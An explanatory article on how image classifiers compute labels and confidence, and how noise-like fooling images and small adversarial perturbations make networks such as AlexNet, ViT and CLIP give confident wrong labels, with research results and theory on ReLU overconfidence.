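# Noise images and small perturbations that fool image classifiers

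## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label and a confidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "school bus" or "7". Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. These networks label ordinary photographs with high accuracy, but the same arithmetic can also lead a network to label meaningless static as a lion with near certainty, or to change its label for a photograph after an alteration that people may not notice. Researchers call the static a fooling image and the alteration an adversarial perturbation.

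### Images as lists of numbers

A computer stores a greyscale image as a rectangular grid of pixels, each represented by one number. In the usual convention, given in *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024), 0 is black, 255 is white, and the numbers between are greys. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A program can write the grid as a single list, row by row. An image of 784 numbers is then a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and altering the image moves the point.

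Three datasets supply most of the images in this field. MNIST has the smallest images. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Its files reverse the usual convention, using 0 for white paper and 255 for black ink. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, including frog, ship and truck. Each image is 32×32×3, or 3,072 numbers, stored as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a far larger collection of web photographs. Most classifiers train on the portion used for an annual contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes as 1,281,167 training photographs, each with one label from 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. Networks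 typically take these photographs as 224×224 colour images, or 150,528 numbers (224×224×3).

The datasets cover very few of the images their formats allow. Even the MNIST format allows 256 to the power 784 different images, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, because a drawn digit requires neighbouring pixels to have similar values. Published accuracy figures cover only the small remainder. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed 50,000 further MNIST test digits that the dataset's creators had made but never distributed. A small network misclassified 0.82% of the usual test digits and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones, so its accuracy fell only slightly on more handwriting from the same archive. The network will return a label for any image in the MNIST format, but its test accuracy doesn't measure how it performs on images unlike those digits.

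### From pixels to logits

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The label is the class with the largest logit.

The simplest way to get logits is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. Dhruv Batra has a worked example in his lecture slides, with an image of only four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three classes. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog logit is

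1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

Other weights applied to the same four pixels give −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship". (The slide shows 61.95 for "ship", which is the sum before adding the bias of −1.2.) The label is "dog". A CIFAR-10 classifier differs only in size. According to the lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), it turns 3,072 numbers into ten class scores, using ten rows of 3,072 weights.

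A deep network puts more layers in front of this calculation. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images for much of the 2010s, the early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture and record how strongly each patch matches. Between layers the network applies a nonlinear step, commonly replacing every negative number with zero. Without such a step, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear classifier. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list for MNIST, a linear classifier mislabels 12% of the test digits, while the convolutional network LeNet-5 mislabels only 0.95%. AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that made deep learning prominent in 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, the last of which produces one logit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. That last layer is a linear classifier like the one in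 the dog example, except that its inputs are the outputs of the layer before it.

### From logits to confidence

Logits can be any size and any sign. To turn them into something that resembles probabilities, classifiers apply a function called softmax. With m classes and logits z₁ to zₘ, the probability for class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)).

The exponential makes every term positive and stretches the gaps between them, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. Course notes from the University of Illinois describe the results only as values that "look like probabilities", for people who want to read them that way. A classifier's confidence is the softmax probability of its top class.

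If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the logits by five gives 10, 5 and 0, whose exponentials are roughly 22,026, 148 and 1. The label and the order of the classes stay the same, but the top class's probability rises to 99.3%.

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Each extra unit of gap between two classes multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7, so confidence climbs quickly. If one class leads every other class by the same margin, confidence reaches 99% at a lead of 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with 1,000. In the four-pixel example, "dog" leads "ship" by 377, and the confidence falls short of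 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

The formula does not ensure that confidence matches how often the classifier is right. *MOMO* (2021), a paper on a system for filing hospital scans, describes a classifier as calibrated when the two match, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a network gives 1,000 images a confidence near 0.9 and labels 750 of them correctly, the difference for that bin is about 0.15. Modern networks also tend to be more confident than accurate, according to *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), which draws on a widely used paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*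 (2017).

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before softmax and changes the confidence but never the label. Multiplying the logits by five, as above, is the same as setting T to 0.2. Setting T to 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 67% to 51%. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) explains that a very small T pushes confidence to 1 and a very large T pushes it down to 1/m, where m is the number of classes. Engineers choose T using a held-back set of labelled images, so the corrected confidence suits images of that kind.

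### No answer for "none of these"

Softmax divides a total of exactly 1 among the listed classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. In CIFAR-10, for example, Krizhevsky defines "automobile" as sedans and similar cars and "truck" as big trucks only, so pickup trucks belong to neither class. A CIFAR-10 classifier shown a pickup must still divide 100% among its ten classes, as it must for a photograph of a teapot or an image of static.

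Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so very low logits for every class don't work as a rejection. Logits of −98, −99 and −100 have the same gaps as 2, 1 and 0, and the top class gets 67% in both cases. The closest a classifier can come to a rejection is an even split, such as 10% for each of ten classes. That output is ambiguous, because an image with equally strong evidence for all ten classes would produce it too.

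An operator could reject any image classified below a chosen confidence. This works only if unfamiliar images get low confidence, which softmax by itself does not guarantee. A designer could also add an eleventh class for everything else, but training would then need examples of everything else, and softmax would still divide 100% among the eleven classes.

### The input gradient

Training a network and fooling one both rely on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that gives how much an output changes per unit change in that number. Training adjusts the network's weights, while fooling it involves adjusting the image's pixels.

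Training adjusts the network's weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. They hold the training images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Wehrwein's *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent* teaches this procedure and its usual shortcut, which computes each step on a small random batch of images. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the top class is correct. Multiplying the logits by five cuts it to 0.007. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between logits long after the label is right, which is plausibly part of why confidence exceeds accuracy.

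The input gradient treats the weights as fixed and the pixels as adjustable. It gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises a chosen logit or loss fastest. In the four-pixel example, the sum for the dog logit multiplies each pixel value by a weight, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the list of pixel values (56, 231, 24 and 2), and the gradient with respect to the pixels is the list of weights (1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0). Brightening the third pixel by 10 therefore adds 21 to the dog logit, while changing the fourth pixel has no effect on it.

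For the label to change from "dog" to "cat", the cat logit must exceed the dog logit. Subtracting the dog weights from the cat weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0) gives −1.3, −1.8, −2.0 and 2.0, which is the gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit with respect to the four pixels. Darkening the first three pixels and brightening the fourth therefore moves the image towards "cat". Raising the fourth pixel from 2 to 255 and lowering the second from 231 to 215 brings the cat logit to 417.2 and the dog logit to 417.1, which flips the label. In an image of only four pixels, this change is obvious.

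The input gradient is the same for every image in a linear classifier, but it varies from image to image in a deep network. The gradient therefore accurately predicts a deep network's response only to small changes in the image, and anyone following it has to recompute it as the image changes. Anyone with a copy of the network can do this with little computation by using backpropagation, the method that computes weight gradients in training. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and yields the input gradient if it continues down to the pixels.

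### Random and optimised changes

A change to an image is random if the pixel values are chosen without using the classifier, and optimised if they are chosen using the classifier's output. A random change and an optimised change of the same size can affect the logits very differently. Suppose each of the four pixels moves up or down by 10. If the directions are chosen by coin toss, the effects on the dog logit partly cancel, and over many trials they average zero. If each pixel instead moves in the direction given by the sign of the input gradient, every pixel that affects the dog logit raises it, for a total rise of 49.

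The starting image may also be noise or a photograph, which gives four cases.

| Starting image | Random change | Optimised change |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | Add a second set of random pixel values to a frame of television static. | Adjust the static repeatedly so that the logit for "lion" keeps rising. |
| **Photograph** | Add film grain to a photograph of a lion. | Shift each pixel of the photograph slightly, in whichever direction raises the logit for "library" above the one for "lion". |

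A method can start from random pixel values and still produce optimised images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with uniformly random pixel values and altered them by random mutation, without using gradients. But their program kept a mutated image only if the classifier's score for some class went up. It checked the score thousands of times, so the resulting images are optimised, even where they still look like static to a person. In descriptions of such images, "noise" can therefore mean either pixel values from a random number generator or a pattern that only looks random.

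## Noise images that classifiers label as familiar objects

A fooling image is an image that a classifier labels as an object with high confidence but that people cannot recognise as one. It need not look like static. The best-known examples come from Nguyen and colleagues, who released them in December 2014 and presented them at a computer vision conference in 2015.

Popular accounts of this work often mix up two sets of images. One set looked like TV static, and its labels included lion, centipede, cheetah and peacock. The "school bus" image came from the other set, and Auburn University's *Auburn researcher shows how artificial intelligence can be fooled* (2018) describes it as alternating yellow and black horizontal lines. However, in *Research Highlights How AI Sees*, on the technology site Slashdot, the user anguyen8 wrote that networks classify TV static as a school bus with 99.99%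 confidence. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures* (2015), a reprint from *Wired*, described the pictures as "simple, randomly generated imagery".

Both sets of images came from a search guided by the classifier's own scores, so neither was random. Such a search shows whether any of the vast number of possible images scores highly, while testing random images would show how the classifier responds to typical static.

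### The evolutionary search

Nguyen and colleagues used two pretrained networks supplied with the software package Caffe. One was a copy of AlexNet, which mislabels 42.6% of held-out ImageNet photographs. The other was a copy of LeNet trained on MNIST.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place per class. Each place holds the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that class. The program repeats four steps:

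1. Pick an image at random from the archive.
2. Copy it and change the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the network and read off its confidence for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the image in a class's place, put the copy there instead.

A mutant of the best "lizard" image can therefore replace the best "peacock" image, and a single run can work on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. The researchers say that searching for one class at a time gave the same results, but they did not publish those data.

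The random change in the second step depends on how the program stores an image. In the pixel encoding, it stores every pixel value separately and starts from uniform random noise. Each value initially has a 10% chance of changing in each copy, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. An ImageNet-sized picture of 256×256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a copy differs from its parent in nearly 20,000 of them at first but in only about 19 after 10,000 generations. After 15,000 generations, more than half of the copies are identical to their parents, so the program does little searching towards the end of a long run.

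In the pattern encoding, the program stores each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network. This network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Its units compute simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, while a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate makes it repeat from top to bottom. A mutation changes the network, so it can alter the whole picture. Each network starts with no intermediate units and gains them over time, so the search tries simple pictures first.

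The pattern encoding can produce recognisable images. People on the website Picbreeder had used it to breed pictures of objects by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own search would also produce recognisable images.

### Confidence on MNIST and ImageNet

For every MNIST digit, the pixel encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The pattern encoding reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. Its images didn't look like handwriting, but some shared features with the digits LeNet labelled them as. Those labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

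The researchers suspected that MNIST was too small a dataset, and that training on 1.3 million photographs might prevent the problem. The pixel encoding did much worse on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The static "lion" was one of the few successes.

The pattern encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% on AlexNet after only 5,000 generations, and many of its images scored 99.99% or more. For real photographs, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a median confidence of 86.7% when AlexNet labelled them correctly and 33.7% when it mislabelled them. A confidence cut-off high enough to reject half of the pattern images would therefore reject more than half of the correctly labelled photographs.

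Many pattern images contained a distinctive feature of the object in the label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Often the feature was repeated many times, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence fell in many cases, though usually only slightly. They concluded that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure. They also proposed that a classifier trained only to separate classes can assign each class a region of image space far larger than its training images occupy.

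AlexNet's confidence was lowest for a block of about 130 dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the network may have been harder to fool on these classes because it had trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of other kinds of object. They also suggested that an image that raises the logit for one breed of spaniel may raise the logits for other spaniels too, so that softmax splits the probability among them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

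Besides evolution, the researchers used gradient ascent to make such images. They started from the average ImageNet image plus faint Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, then adjusted the pixels along the gradient of the classifier's confidence in a chosen class until that confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images for 20 example classes were mostly unrecognisable. Pulling the image back towards the average image at every step made the objects easier to recognise and lowered the mean confidence to 98.6%.

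### Fooling more than one network

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images depend on quirks of one network or on features that many networks share. They evolved pattern images on one network and showed them to another. One test used two AlexNets that differed only in the random weights from which training began. Each AlexNet was shown the images evolved on the other, and on average it gave 64.4% of them the same label as the original network. But both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. For two LeNets, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

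Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the original label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper network from Google, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The networks evidently share some of the features that the search found, although the near-certain confidence is mostly specific to the network that guided the search.

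Combining several networks did not prevent fooling. The researchers averaged the confidences of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and ran the search against the average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network. The median average confidence over all classes was 65.2%.

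In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured transfer between networks for images that started as photographs and ended as colour noise. His program keeps lowering the loss for the photograph's correct label while keeping the image at least a set L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) from the original. The network that supplies the gradients still assigns the correct label with about 100% confidence, even when the change is as large as the content of the image. Borji analysed only images that kept their label, which guarantees perfect accuracy, but the attack succeeded on nearly all images.

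Other networks often labelled these images differently. A network of a different design gave the same label to about 97% of them on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the figure fell to zero for larger changes. Some of the agreement probably comes from traces of the original picture. On CIFAR-10, a second network still gave the correct label to 49% of the most heavily altered images, but to only about 15% when Borji added random Gaussian noise of the same L2 size to the same photographs. The optimised change evidently preserves more of the photograph than random noise does.

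Nguyen and colleagues' figures only partly fit this trend. Their two AlexNets gave the same label more often than their two LeNets, but did so with 99% confidence much less often. Their images were also regular patterns, which may transfer differently from pixel noise.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. They did this with pattern images on both datasets. For MNIST, they put 6,000 fooling images into an eleventh class and trained a new LeNet. They then evolved images that fooled the new network, added 1,000 of those to the class, and trained another network. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

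The search still succeeded against every network in the series. Median confidence was 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but above 97% for all the others, including 99.15% for the fifteenth.

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class. When they repeated the search on the retrained AlexNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network was no less accurate on real photographs. But retraining did not prevent fooling when the extra class contained fewer fooling images.

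The retrained AlexNet had probably learned to recognise computer-generated patterns. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class, along with unrecognisable ones. The researchers suggest that such patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why retraining failed on MNIST.

### Noise without optimisation

In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested how classifiers respond to unoptimised random noise. They treated these images as "rubbish class" examples, their term for inputs that a person would assign to none of the classes. They drew each pixel value independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, making 10,000 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any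 class a probability above 0.5.

| Data and classifier | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, same network with a separate yes-or-no output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, radial basis function network | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

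A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function network gives a class a high score only when the image is close to a stored point. The radial basis function network made no errors on the noise, while even the linear classifier made errors on most of the images. Classifiers other than deep networks can therefore also label noise confidently, and such images can be found without a search.

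But the noise did not produce every label. Of the MNIST maxout network's errors, 45.3% were "5" and none were "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Nguyen and colleagues had attempted the harder task of finding an image for each class.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, on CIFAR-10, one step of optimisation is often enough to make a classifier label noise as a chosen class. They took a random noise image and moved its pixels once along the input gradient of that class's probability. A single attempt succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. Anyone can retry with fresh noise until an attempt works. They called evolutionary search "overkill" for this task, but allowed that ImageNet might need it. They also trained a maxout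 network to make no errors on plain Gaussian noise, but noise with one gradient step added still fooled it.

Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to television static. Its threshold was a probability of 0.5, much lower than the 99% of the famous images. The noise is also more extreme than any stored picture, since MNIST pixels in the paper run from 0 to 1 and about two thirds of the values drawn from this Gaussian distribution fall outside that range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that nearly linear classifiers become more confident as inputs move further from the training data, so noise within the normal pixel range might produce lower figures.

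Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet results give a rough upper limit on how confidently the classifier labels ordinary static. Their pixel-encoding runs began with uniform noise in the normal pixel range, and the archive kept the best image for each class. The median class ended at 21.59% confidence, so no random starting image can have scored higher than that for a typical class. A starting image could still have scored highly for one of the few classes that classifiers tend to assign to static, such as "frog" on CIFAR-10.

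### Newer image classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network from 2015. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer from 2020 that splits an image into patches of 16×16 pixels and processes them with the transformer design used in language models. Gupta and colleagues ran each search with the 2015 settings and again with a larger budget, measured in classifier queries per class.

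They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, picks one pixel and one of its three colour values at random, and replaces that value with a random number. It keeps the change if the confidence for the target class rises and undoes it otherwise, then tries again. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
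|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel encoding, 2015 settings | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel encoding, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Pattern encoding, 2015 settings | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Pattern encoding, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures for the 2015 settings are close to the original ones, so the old result replicates. But static rarely fooled AlexNet in 2015 because the search stopped too early. With about six times as many queries, the median rises from 26% to nearly 100%.

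SPOOF gets high-confidence labels from classifiers by changing only 1.25% to 3.62% of the pixels in a black image, depending on the classifier. On the older networks, it still had trouble reaching high confidence for some classes. The mean confidence on AlexNet was only 75.4%, far below the median of 96.9%, while the mean on ViT-B/16 was 99.4%. Starting from random pixels instead of a black image made the classifiers harder to fool.

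Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 the easiest of the three classifiers to fool. This holds for the pixel encoding and for SPOOF, but AlexNet gave the pattern images higher confidence than ViT-B/16 did. The comparison uses only one trained copy of each design, so it does not show whether ViT-B/16 was easier to fool because of its transformer design or because of how its developers trained it. The results also do not directly measure the stronger classifiers that have appeared since 2020.

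Retraining helped less than it had in 2015. Gupta and colleagues retrained the classifiers with 10,000 fooling images as an added class, then ran SPOOF with a budget of 150,000 queries. It reached median confidence of 97.2% on AlexNet, 99.7% on ResNet-50 and nearly 100% on ViT-B/16. For pattern images on AlexNet, the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found a drop from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining helped most clearly on ResNet-50, where the median for the pixel encoding fell from 79.5% to 2.6%.

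The 2025 result probably differs from the 2015 one because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. The 2025 result shows that retraining only the final layer is a weak defence, but it does not contradict the earlier success with full retraining.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports the closest large test of synthetic images that nobody optimised. It tested methods for flagging out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data, on many ImageNet classifiers. The test images included simple synthetic ones that resemble no photograph, such as a faulty camera might produce. Many methods, including some that worked well on natural photographs of unfamiliar objects, failed to flag these supposedly easy images.

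Noise images can get past a confidence filter with scores well below 99%. In an example with a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to set the confidence cut-off at 38% to keep 95% of genuine ImageNet photographs, so any noise image that scored above 38% would also pass.

### Models that connect images with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated content. In practice, even a good match scores about 0.3. A user can make CLIP classify an image by giving it several captions and taking the best match, and one of those captions can be "random noise".

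In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared a plain noise image with ten famous paintings. CLIP scored the noise at most 0.18 against the paintings' titles and 0.28 against the caption "Random noise image". It therefore matched the noise to the correct description when that description was included. The comparison used only one noise image, so it does not give an error rate.

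Freiberger and colleagues could still fool CLIP with optimised images. They started from random pixels and used the gradient to raise the lowest of CLIP's scores for how well the image matched the titles of ten paintings. After 1,000 steps, one unrecognisable image scored 0.54 or 0.55 against every title, while the real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. The same image scored only 0.24 against "Random noise image", so adding that caption to the list would not have exposed the image as noise.

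This kind of fooling mainly affects image search. The image matches all ten titles almost equally well, so a classifier choosing among them would not strongly favour any one. A search, however, ranks many images against a single caption. An image that Freiberger and colleagues optimised for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted classes.

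Freiberger and colleagues altered photographs by up to 15 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. The altered images also outscored real photographs on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that, like CLIP, match images with text. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image network was somewhat more resistant.

CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its embedding space, and the researchers suspected that this gap partly explained why the fooling image worked. When they moved the two regions closer together, the original fooling image outscored 3.2% of real photographs, down from 99.92%. But a new image optimised against the altered model outscored 63.2%. Optimising again thus recovered much of the effect, as it did when SPOOF was used against retrained classifiers.

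Vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V answer questions about an image in free text, so they can reply that they see only noise. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4V first answered a question about a photograph correctly. As Gaussian noise was added, its answers became confused, and it finally declined to answer, describing multicoloured noise patterns. Anthropic's Claude correctly placed a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, but it still gave an answer when the photograph was heavily blurred, naming Lake Como in Italy with a stated confidence of 75%. These are single examples from models that their developers have since replaced, and both started from real photographs. Whether current vision-language models name objects in pure static remains an open question.

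Testing whether noise fools a model that answers questions about images would need more care than testing an ordinary classifier, because the answer may come from the wording of the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines cases where a model given no image answers as though it had seen one. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a related effect on a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. When the researchers deleted 75% of the image data before it reached the language part of the model, accuracy fell by only about 3% for two of the models they tested. If a model names a dog when shown static and asked which animal is present, the noise may have nothing to do with the answer. A fair test would also ask the same question without any image.

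## Why confidence can be high far from every training image, and what lowers it

A classifier trains on a limited set of photographs, but it must give a label and a confidence to every image its input format allows. Nguyen and colleagues offer this mismatch as their leading explanation of fooling images. The networks they fooled are discriminative models, which learn p(label | image), the probability of each label given an image. They do not learn p(image), the probability of the image itself occurring. Models that learn p(image) are called generative models.

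The training loss of a discriminative model becomes low once the boundaries between classes separate the training images correctly, regardless of where else the boundaries run. But those boundaries divide all of pixel space among the classes, so the "cheetah" region contains the cheetah photographs and probably far more images that don't look like anything recognizable. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence because it is far from any boundary, even if it is also far from any photograph of a cheetah.

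Suppose a classifier sorts cherries from melons by diameter alone, and the melon logit exceeds the cherry logit by 0.5 for every centimetre above 11. It classifies a 20-centimetre melon as a melon with 98.9% confidence. It also classifies a 40-centimetre beach ball as a melon, with 99.99995% confidence, because the ball is further from the 11-centimetre boundary.

This explanation is incomplete because dividing up the space determines only the labels. Whether confidence rises or falls with distance from the training data depends on how the network computes its logits.

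### Following a ray out of the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost every direction. ReLU is a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, and networks with convolutions, skip connections and the usual forms of pooling.

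The proof relies on the network being piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. When the set of units that are on is fixed, every step is linear, so the whole network is a linear classifier with logits Vx + a. Here x is the list of pixel values, V holds one row of weights per class, and a holds one constant per class. The images that share an on-off pattern form a linear region, which has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

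Multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a growing factor α moves the image along a straight ray away from the all-black image. The ray can't leave a region and later return to it, because each region is convex and would also contain the stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of V for that class and vₖ · x is the sum of its weights times the pixel values. The gap between classes k and l is therefore

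α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ).

The gap between the score of the class with the largest vₖ · x and every other class's score grows at a constant rate, while the constants stay the same size. These gaps grow without limit, so the softmax confidence tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rows of weights in a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this assumption failing for a normally trained network. The theorem holds for "almost any" image because two classes tie for the fastest growth in a few exceptional directions.

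A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is enough to show the effect. Let the hidden units be

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 4 − 2x₂),

and let the logit for A be 0.5h₁ and the logit for B be 0.5h₂. Starting from the image with pixel values 0.5 and 1, the ray gives these results:

| α | Pixel values | h₁ | h₂ | Logit of A minus logit of B | Label and confidence |
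|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | B, 88.1% |
| 1 | 0.5, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | tie, 50% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | A, 92.4% |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | A, 99.6% |
| 10 | 5, 10 | 29 | 0 | 14.5 | A, 99.99995% |

The unit h₁ switches on at α = 1/3, and h₂ switches off at α = 2. No unit changes state after that, so the gap is 1.5α − 0.5 for the rest of the ray.

Temperature scaling only moves the effect to larger α. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the confidence at α = 4 from 99.6% to 63%, but at α = 40 the confidence is again 99.7%. Rejecting low-confidence images doesn't help either, since these fooling images have high confidence.

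A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, which reduces overconfidence far from the training images but doesn't eliminate it. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), such a network's confidence in a two-class problem can approach a constant below 100% as inputs move farther away, but that constant need not be 50%.

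### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

The radial basis function network, which made no errors on random noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' test, behaves in the opposite way. Its logit for class k is a weighted sum over the training images,

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where ‖x − xₗ‖ is the L2 distance from x to training image xₗ, the αₖₗ are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly an image's influence fades. Far from all the training images, every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then close to zero too, and softmax divides the probability almost evenly.

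Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every class's probability lies within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training image is at least

(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.2. Any image further than that from all the training images gets between 9% and 11% for each class.

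This network trains with the same loss as an ordinary classifier, is just as discriminative, and also divides all of pixel space among its classes. Learning p(label | image) without p(image) therefore makes confident errors on strange images possible but not inevitable. ReLU networks make such errors because their logits also keep growing linearly beyond the data.

### Images with bounded pixel values

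The theorem does not apply directly to real images. Pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit, and a ray may reach the edge of the permitted range before confidence becomes high. This happens in the two-pixel example if valid values run from 0 to 1. The all-black image then gets the highest confidence of any valid image, 88.1%, and no valid image gets more than 62% for class A.

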